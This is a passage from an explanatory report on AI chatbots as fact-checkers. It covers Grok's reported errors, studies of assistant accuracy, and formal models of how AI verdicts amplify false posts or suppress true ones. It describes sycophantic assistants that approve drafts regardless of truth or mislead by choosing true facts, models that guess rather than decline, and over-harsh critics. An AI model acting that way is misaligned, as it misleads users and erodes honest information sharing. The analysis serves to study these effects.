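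In the second error, Grok endorsed a false claim. On March 8, an account on X posted a video of a large fire near Glasgow's Central Station and claimed it showed Tel Aviv after an Iranian missile attack. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that when users asked Grok about the video, it agreed the fire was in Tel Aviv and said the footage was consistent with reports of missile debris. That reply no longer exists, but Grok later wrongly said the video showed a fire in Tel Aviv in 2024.

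Grok endorsed a false post in the Glasgow case and denied a true one in the Minab case. The most commonly reported consequence of wrong denials is that people attack whoever shared the item. In August 2025, Grok wrongly identified a photo of a malnourished girl in Gaza as an old picture from Yemen, and people publicly accused a French lawmaker who had shared it of spreading disinformation. Such accusations could deter others from sharing true content, but nobody seems to have measured whether they do.

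### How reliable current assistants are

These errors involved breaking news, when there may be no reliable report for an assistant to find. In 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, tested this by asking Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim before publishing its fact-check. It found 39 major errors in five months, such as saying that an AI-generated image of a damaged plane window was real. When it asked again after publication, some models corrected themselves, often citing the new article, while others repeated the error or made a new one.

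Full Fact doesn't say how many answers it collected, so the 39 errors can't be turned into an error rate. It also asked mostly about claims it was debunking, so its test shows little about how often assistants doubt true ones. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date and said its website consistently debunked the same claims when the company retested them. OpenAI pointed out that Full Fact used a developer channel and gave the model links to social media posts rather than the images. These are fair points about a typical user's experience, but a bot tagged under a post also has to work from whatever it can retrieve.

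Access to good fact-checks seems to matter more than the model's own reasoning. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had already fact-checked, and concluded that reasoning and web search were not enough for reliable fact-checking. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* notes that models could do worse on breaking news, since most of the claims were older than the test. The usefulness of web search depends on the sources it finds. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025), which used 100 claims on topics prone to misinformation, Perplexity relied on the most credible sources, while GPT-4o cited unreliable ones more often on sensitive topics.

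Fact-checkers can also make their work harder for assistants to use by blocking the programs that AI companies use to collect web pages. ASL19 cites a survey in which 14.6% of fact-checking organizations blocked these programs and another 22.6% didn't know whether they did.

Newer models answer more factual questions correctly, but some still guess instead of declining to answer. In tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, some leading models guessed on more than half of the factual questions they couldn't answer correctly, while others guessed much less often.

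This doesn't mean that more than half of a model's answers are wrong. Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. If the first guesses on 60% of the other 30 and the second on 10%, they give 18 and three wrong answers respectively. The two models know the same amount, but the first would far more often mislead a user who trusts definite answers. The test measures knowledge of facts, so it doesn't show how often these models misjudge a post after searching the web.

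### What usage records cannot show

None of these records show whether a verdict changed what anyone shared. Wack and Warren did not observe whether users accepted Grok's answers. Researchers could check whether people who asked about a post went on to repost it, but that wouldn't show whether the verdict influenced them. People who are told "true" are mostly asking about different posts from people who are told "false", and they might have been more willing to repost those posts even without a verdict.

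Researchers could partly get around this by using Grok's inconsistency. When Grok gives different people opposite verdicts on the same video, as it did with Minab, they could compare what those people shared afterwards. This would work best if the differences were close to random and did not depend on how each person worded the question. The effect on onlookers is harder to isolate, because X's view counts show how many people saw a reply but not what they would have shared without it. X could run a proper experiment by delaying some of Grok's answers at random, though this would leave some people without a correct answer when they needed it.

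The records also cover only posts that are already public. When someone asks a private assistant about a draft and then decides not to post it, researchers have nothing on the platform to count.

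## Models of the trade-off between amplification and overcorrection

Usage records don't include the drafts people abandon, but a formal model can still show which quantities determine whether an assistant mainly amplifies false content or suppresses true content.

### One assistant and many drafts

Suppose many people each show an assistant a draft, and the assistant either criticizes it or approves of it. The outcome depends on five quantities:

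- p, the share of drafts that are false
- s, the chance that the assistant criticizes a false draft
- f, the chance that it criticizes a true draft (a false positive)
- d, the fall in the chance of posting after criticism
- u, the rise in the chance of posting after approval

Both d and u are relative to what the person would have done without an assistant. For each draft, the expected changes in the number of posts are

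false posts: p[(1 − s)u − sd]

true posts: (1 − p)[(1 − f)u − fd]

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 drafts are false, criticism lowers the chance of posting by 20 percentage points (d = 0.2), and approval raises it by 10 (u = 0.1). A balanced critic criticizes 90 of the false drafts, which prevents 18 posts, and approves the other 10, which adds one, so false posts fall by 17. It also criticizes 180 of the 900 true drafts, which prevents 36 posts, and approves the other 720, which adds 72, so true posts rise by 36. The table compares this assistant with a flatterer and a harsh critic, both for these drafts and for 1,000 drafts of which half are false.

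| Assistant | s | f | False posts (10% of drafts false) | True posts (10% false) | False posts (50% false) | True posts (50% false) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatterer | 0.1 | 0.02 | +7 | +85 | +35 | +47 |
| Balanced critic | 0.9 | 0.2 | −17 | +36 | −85 | +20 |
| Harsh critic | 0.95 | 0.6 | −18.5 | −72 | −92.5 | −40 |

The effect on false posts changes direction at s = u/(u + d), where (1 − s)u equals sd. With these numbers, that threshold is one-third, and it is the same for f. An assistant therefore amplifies false content if it criticizes fewer than a third of false drafts, and causes overcorrection if it criticizes more than a third of true ones.

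The share of false drafts determines how much each kind of mistake matters, but it doesn't change the break-even point. When 10% of drafts are false, replacing the balanced critic with the harsh one stops 1.5 more false posts and loses 108 true ones, or 72 true posts for each false one. When half are false, the replacement loses eight true posts for each additional false one it stops.

Estimates of this share depend heavily on what researchers count. In *Fighting misinformation or fighting for information?*, Acerbi, Altay and Mercier (2022) start from 5%, roughly the share of people's news that comes from unreliable sources in the United States and Europe. In their model, people accept 60% of reliable news and 30% of misinformation, and the score is the amount of reliable news they accept minus the amount of misinformation they accept. They report that rejecting all misinformation improves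 the score about as much as raising acceptance of reliable news by one percentage point. Their starting values actually give a figure closer to 1.6 points, but either figure implies that when misinformation is rare, a small drop in acceptance of reliable news can cancel the benefit of a much larger drop in acceptance of misinformation.

The 5% figure leaves out people's own posts, which are what they would show an assistant. Grok rated about half of the posts people asked it about as false, and *Fact-check?* found that this share varied little by topic, from 42% for science and climate to 51% for religion and identity. But people ask Grok about posts they doubt, and they usually believe what they write themselves. The share of their own drafts that are false could be well below half, and nobody appears to have measured it.

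### Weighing the harms

The best assistant also depends on how much harm a false post does compared with the good a true one does. When 10% of drafts are false and the harm and good are equal, the flatterer does best, because 85 extra true posts outweigh seven extra false ones. The balanced critic does best once a false post does about twice as much harm as a true post does good, and the harsh critic does best only once it does 72 times as much. When half of the drafts are false, these thresholds fall to about 0.2 times and 8 times.

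A post falsely claiming that the HPV vaccine causes infertility could plausibly do 72 times as much harm as an ordinary true post does good, but a post with the wrong release date for a film could not. An assistant may therefore be right to criticize health claims more readily than trivia. Acerbi and colleagues doubt that such lopsided weights are realistic, because reliable news could rebut any falsehood and would then do as much good as the falsehood does harm. That may be true of a rebuttal that people see and believe, but most true posts don't rebut anything. *A Bayesian Model for False Information Belief Impact* (2018) treats the balance between containing false information and containing true information as something network operators can optimize.

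Another way to compare assistants is by the resulting mix of posts. *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time to Reduce the Sharing of Misinformation* (2021) points out that this mix can improve even when discernment stays the same.

Suppose 10% of the 1,000 drafts are false and people would have posted 60% of the drafts without an assistant. The share of posts that are false would then be 10% without an assistant, 9.7% with the flatterer, 6.9% with the balanced critic and 8.1% with the harsh critic. This share is higher with the harsh critic than with the balanced one, although the harsh critic stops more false posts. The flatterer slightly lowers the share but increases the number of false posts, so measuring only the share can miss amplification.

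### Which inputs researchers have measured

Most measurements come from headlines rather than drafts. The balanced critic's rates match those of ChatGPT 3.5 in *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*. In that experiment, sharing rose by 11 points after a correct "true" verdict, which gives some support to an approval effect of 10 points. However, "false" verdicts had no significant effect on sharing, so a criticism effect of 20 points may be much too high.

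In the 2022 experiment with a 75%-accurate classifier, the estimated effects were about three points for approval and five for doubt, though neither was statistically significant. With these values, the effects of all three assistants are in the same directions as before but only about a quarter to a third as large.

The value of s also depends on the request, since models that correct nearly every false claim in a plain question leave many uncorrected in a writing task. The formula counts a draft as approved whenever the assistant doesn't criticize it. This assumption is more accurate for a polished rewrite than for an answer like "I can't confirm this".

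The formula also leaves out revision. The balanced critic criticizes false drafts by 90 people. If a tenth of them fixed the error and posted the result, there would be nine more true posts. And because the formula counts posts instead of readers, it does not capture the harm from an assistant that makes a false post more persuasive.

### One verdict shown to everyone

In the draft model, one person's decision doesn't affect anyone else's. But when a platform puts an AI label on a story, everyone sees the same verdict and may also see how others responded. *One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this situation by adding an AI verdict to the standard model of an information cascade, in which people make judgments in sequence, follow earlier signals and stop revealing what they themselves think.

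A story is equally likely to be true or false, and people judge it one after another. Each person has a private impression, which is right with probability q and independent of other people's impressions. They also see the AI's verdict, which is right with probability a, and the judgments of everyone before them, but not those people's impressions. They then give whichever answer is more likely to be right.

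The model combines evidence using log-odds. A signal with accuracy a adds log(a/(1 − a)) to the log-odds of the answer it supports, and an opposing signal subtracts its own value. If q is 0.7, one person's impression adds log(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time, so its verdict has a weight of log(0.75/0.25), or 1.10. If its verdict is "true" and the first person's impression is "false", the total is 1.10 − 0.85 = 0.25 in favor of "true", so this person answers "true". Someone with the opposite impression would also answer "true", so others can't infer the person's impression from the answer. The second person and everyone after them are therefore in the same position as the first, so they all copy the AI, and the crowd is right 75% of the time.

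If the AI is right only 69% of the time, its verdict is worth log(0.69/0.31), or 0.80, slightly less than one impression. The first person now follows their own impression, and later people can learn from the answer:

1. If the first person agrees with the AI, the public evidence for its verdict rises to 0.80 + 0.85 = 1.65. No single impression can outweigh this, so everyone else follows the AI.
2. If the first person disagrees, the public evidence is 0.80 − 0.85 = −0.05, and the second person also follows their own impression.
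3. If the second person disagrees with the AI too, the evidence falls to −0.90, and everyone else rejects the verdict. If the second person agrees with the AI, the evidence returns to 0.80, and the third person is in the position the first was in.

Let x be the chance that the crowd ends up following the AI. When the AI is right, each impression agrees with it 70% of the time. The crowd follows the AI if the first person agrees (0.7), or if the first disagrees, the second agrees and the process starts again (0.3 × 0.7 × x). This gives

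x = 0.7 + 0.21x, so x = 0.7/0.79 = 0.886

When the AI is wrong, each impression agrees with it only 30% of the time, so

x = 0.3 + 0.21x, so x = 0.3/0.79 = 0.380

The crowd therefore corrects a wrong verdict 62.0% of the time. Overall, it is right 0.69 × 0.886 + 0.31 × 0.620 = 80.4% of the time.

| Crowd is right | AI right 69% of the time | AI right 75% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI is right | 88.6% | 100% |
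| When the AI is wrong | 62.0% | 0% |
| Overall | 80.4% | 75% |

The more accurate AI makes the crowd less accurate because it stops people from contributing what they know. People stop contributing whenever a is at least q. With q at 0.7, the crowd would be more accurate if people treated the AI as weak evidence instead of copying it, unless the AI was right more than 84.5% of the time.

The 84.5% threshold rises if following a wrong AI is worse than overruling a right one. If it is five times as bad, the AI must be right 96.5% of the time for copying it to be the best choice. Lu and colleagues describe the extra weight as the harm from amplifying a falsehood, but a wrong AI can also make a crowd reject a true story. In this model, the AI is equally accurate on true and false stories, so counting belief in false stories as worse than disbelief in true ones would not change the threshold.

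Copying also makes agreement misleading. If 10 people in a row repeat the verdict of an AI that is right 75% of the time, the odds that the verdict is right are still 3 to 1. An observer who mistook the 10 answers for independent impressions would put the odds at about 4,800 to 1.

The results also depend on how common false stories are. If people know that nine in ten stories are true, they start with log-odds of log(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, in favor of "true". A "false" verdict from the AI that is right 75% of the time reduces this to 1.10. One impression that the story is false can't overturn that, so everyone calls the story true. The AI would have to be right more than 95% of the time for people to follow its "false" verdict regardless of their own impressions.

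### How people weigh the AI in practice

Lu and colleagues compared the model with data from the 2022 experiment on COVID-19 stories, in which 480 groups of 11 people judged stories in turn. The AI was right 75% of the time, while people judging alone were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. According to the model, the AI's verdict carried as much weight as about 18 people's impressions, and everyone should have copied it.

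The first person gave the same answer as the AI in about 65% of groups, but all 11 people did so in only 4% of the groups that saw the AI's verdict before forming an impression and 12% of those that saw it afterwards.

The researchers then estimated how much weight people gave each signal. When people saw the AI's verdict after forming their own impression, they gave it about half as much weight as that impression, or about as much as 3.5 judgments by earlier participants. When they saw the verdict first, they gave it about as much weight as six earlier judgments. These weights varied widely between people. About 20% gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, which in the model is enough for them to follow it outright. About 46% clearly favored their own impression, and the rest were hard to classify.

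The AI still made groups less accurate when it was wrong. The majority was then right in 33% to 38% of groups, compared with about 54% of groups without AI. When the AI was right, the majority was right in 71% of groups. Together, these figures imply that the majority was right in about 62% of groups with AI, so these people would have been right more often if they had copied it. The 80% and 75% results suggest the opposite because they assume that people are right 70% of the time on their own. For people who are right 51.5% of the time, copying the AI is best once it is right more than about 53% of the time.

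In practice, the crowd's accuracy depends on how accurate people think the AI is. Suppose people are right 70% of the time and an AI is right only 55% of the time, but people believe the AI is more accurate than they are. The crowd will be right 55% of the time, instead of the 77% it could achieve by treating the AI as weak evidence. Underrating a good AI reduces accuracy less. If the same people treated an AI that was right 95% of the time as weak evidence, the crowd would still be right 87% of the time.

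### Possible remedies

In the researchers' simulations, giving each person an independent AI verdict was the most reliable remedy. They simulated a crowd in which 60% of people gave the AI too little weight and 40% gave it too much. With an AI that was right 85% of the time, independent verdicts raised the crowd's accuracy from 85% to 99%. With an AI that was right 60% of the time, they raised it from 77% to 88%.

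Current models are probably not independent enough for gains this large. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard both answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

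Two wrong verdicts on the same true-or-false item always match, so what matters is whether models are wrong about the same items. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) comes closer to measuring this. It found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) estimates that 10 AI agents running the same model are equivalent to only about 1.4 independent forecasters. The usual formula for the equivalent number is N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ), where N is the number of forecasters and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.78, three models would be equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

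Such correlations partly reflect the questions, since models will often fail together on hard ones. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on what we count as independence, and on which models and questions we include. On real posts, Grok and Perplexity gave the same rating only about half the time, so their verdicts may be less alike than these correlations imply. Even when independent verdicts help the crowd, they don't protect everyone in it. Grok gave different people different answers about the video from Minab, and each wrong answer could still mislead whoever received it.

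Another remedy is to call in an expert when a crowd is slow to settle, because crowds take longer to settle when the AI is wrong. But the difference is small. With q at 0.7, people stop using their own impressions from about the third person onward in both cases (2.6 on average when the AI is right and 3.2 when it is wrong). In the simulated mixed crowd with the stronger AI, only 13% of stories went to an expert under this remedy, because people who overrated the AI made the crowd settle too quickly.

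Showing the verdict late doesn't solve the problem either. A strong AI sways everyone who judges after it, while the overall count may still reflect earlier judgments. A simpler step is to tell readers which judgments people made after seeing an AI verdict. This would help readers avoid mistaking copied answers for independent ones, though it wouldn't correct a wrong verdict.

### How far the cascade model applies

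The model assumes that every judgment is visible. On a real platform, users can see when someone reposts a story but not when someone believes its "false" label and scrolls past, so the visible reactions may overstate how many people accept the story.

The assumption that people form independent impressions is also doubtful. In the experiment, the rate at which people agreed with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% across stories, and about a third of groups settled against the AI whether it was right or wrong. Some stories seem to give most people the same impression. If everyone shared one impression that was right 70% of the time, the crowd with the 69% AI would always end up following that impression, and so would be right less often than the crowd that copies the 75% AI. The weaker AI's advantage therefore depends on people making different mistakes.

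The sudden drop in accuracy when the AI becomes as accurate as one person also results partly from simplifying assumptions. It occurs only if everyone is equally accurate and the AI answers just "true" or "false". If the AI gives a score instead, only some scores are strong enough to make everyone follow them, and the chance of immediate copying rises smoothly as the AI improves.

The model fits private replies to drafts even less well. Users don't see how others responded, and two people who ask about the same claim may get different answers. The reply can also depend on what the user already thinks. A completely sycophantic assistant approves of a draft whether it is true or false, so its approval has a log-likelihood ratio of log(1/1), or zero, and provides no evidence. A user who doesn't know this may treat the approval as evidence. Someone who is 70% sure of a claim and thinks the assistant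 is right 75% of the time would become 87.5% sure if it agreed. Batista and Griffiths similarly found that examples chosen to fit a user's guess raised the user's confidence without adding any information about the world.

This kind of assistant makes each person surer of their own impression rather than making everyone copy one verdict, so its effect is closer to that of the flatterer in the draft model. Warning users about sycophancy may help less when the assistant states only true facts. In simulations by Chandra and colleagues, users who knew that a chatbot might be sycophantic were misled more often when it selected true facts than when it could make facts up. The researchers suggest that sycophancy is harder to notice when the chatbot selects true facts.

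Private replies can still create agreement whose source is hidden. If a thousand people ask the same assistant about a rumor and get the same wrong answer, their posts will agree, and no label will show readers that the posts have a common source.

An assistant may also learn from posts that it helped to shape, whereas the cascade model treats its verdict as coming from outside the crowd. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model this kind of feedback. People repeatedly average their beliefs with those of others they listen to, and with the output of an AI, g, which changes over time as

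g(t+1) = ρg(t) + (1 − ρ)m(t)

Here m(t) is a weighted average of people's beliefs at time t, and ρ (not the correlation above) is the weight the AI gives its own past output. A low ρ means the AI updates quickly. Acemoglu and colleagues compare the belief that people eventually settle on with the average of what they knew at the start. When the AI updates too quickly, almost no way of weighting people's beliefs reliably brings the group closer to that average than it would get without AI, because the AI keeps learning from beliefs it has already influenced. Slower updating can help, and so can separate systems that each learn about one topic from the people informed about it.

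This model describes beliefs across a population rather than individual fact-checks, but a similar loop could arise when an assistant searches recent posts to check a claim. If some of those posts repeat the assistant's earlier verdict, it could mistake them for independent confirmation.
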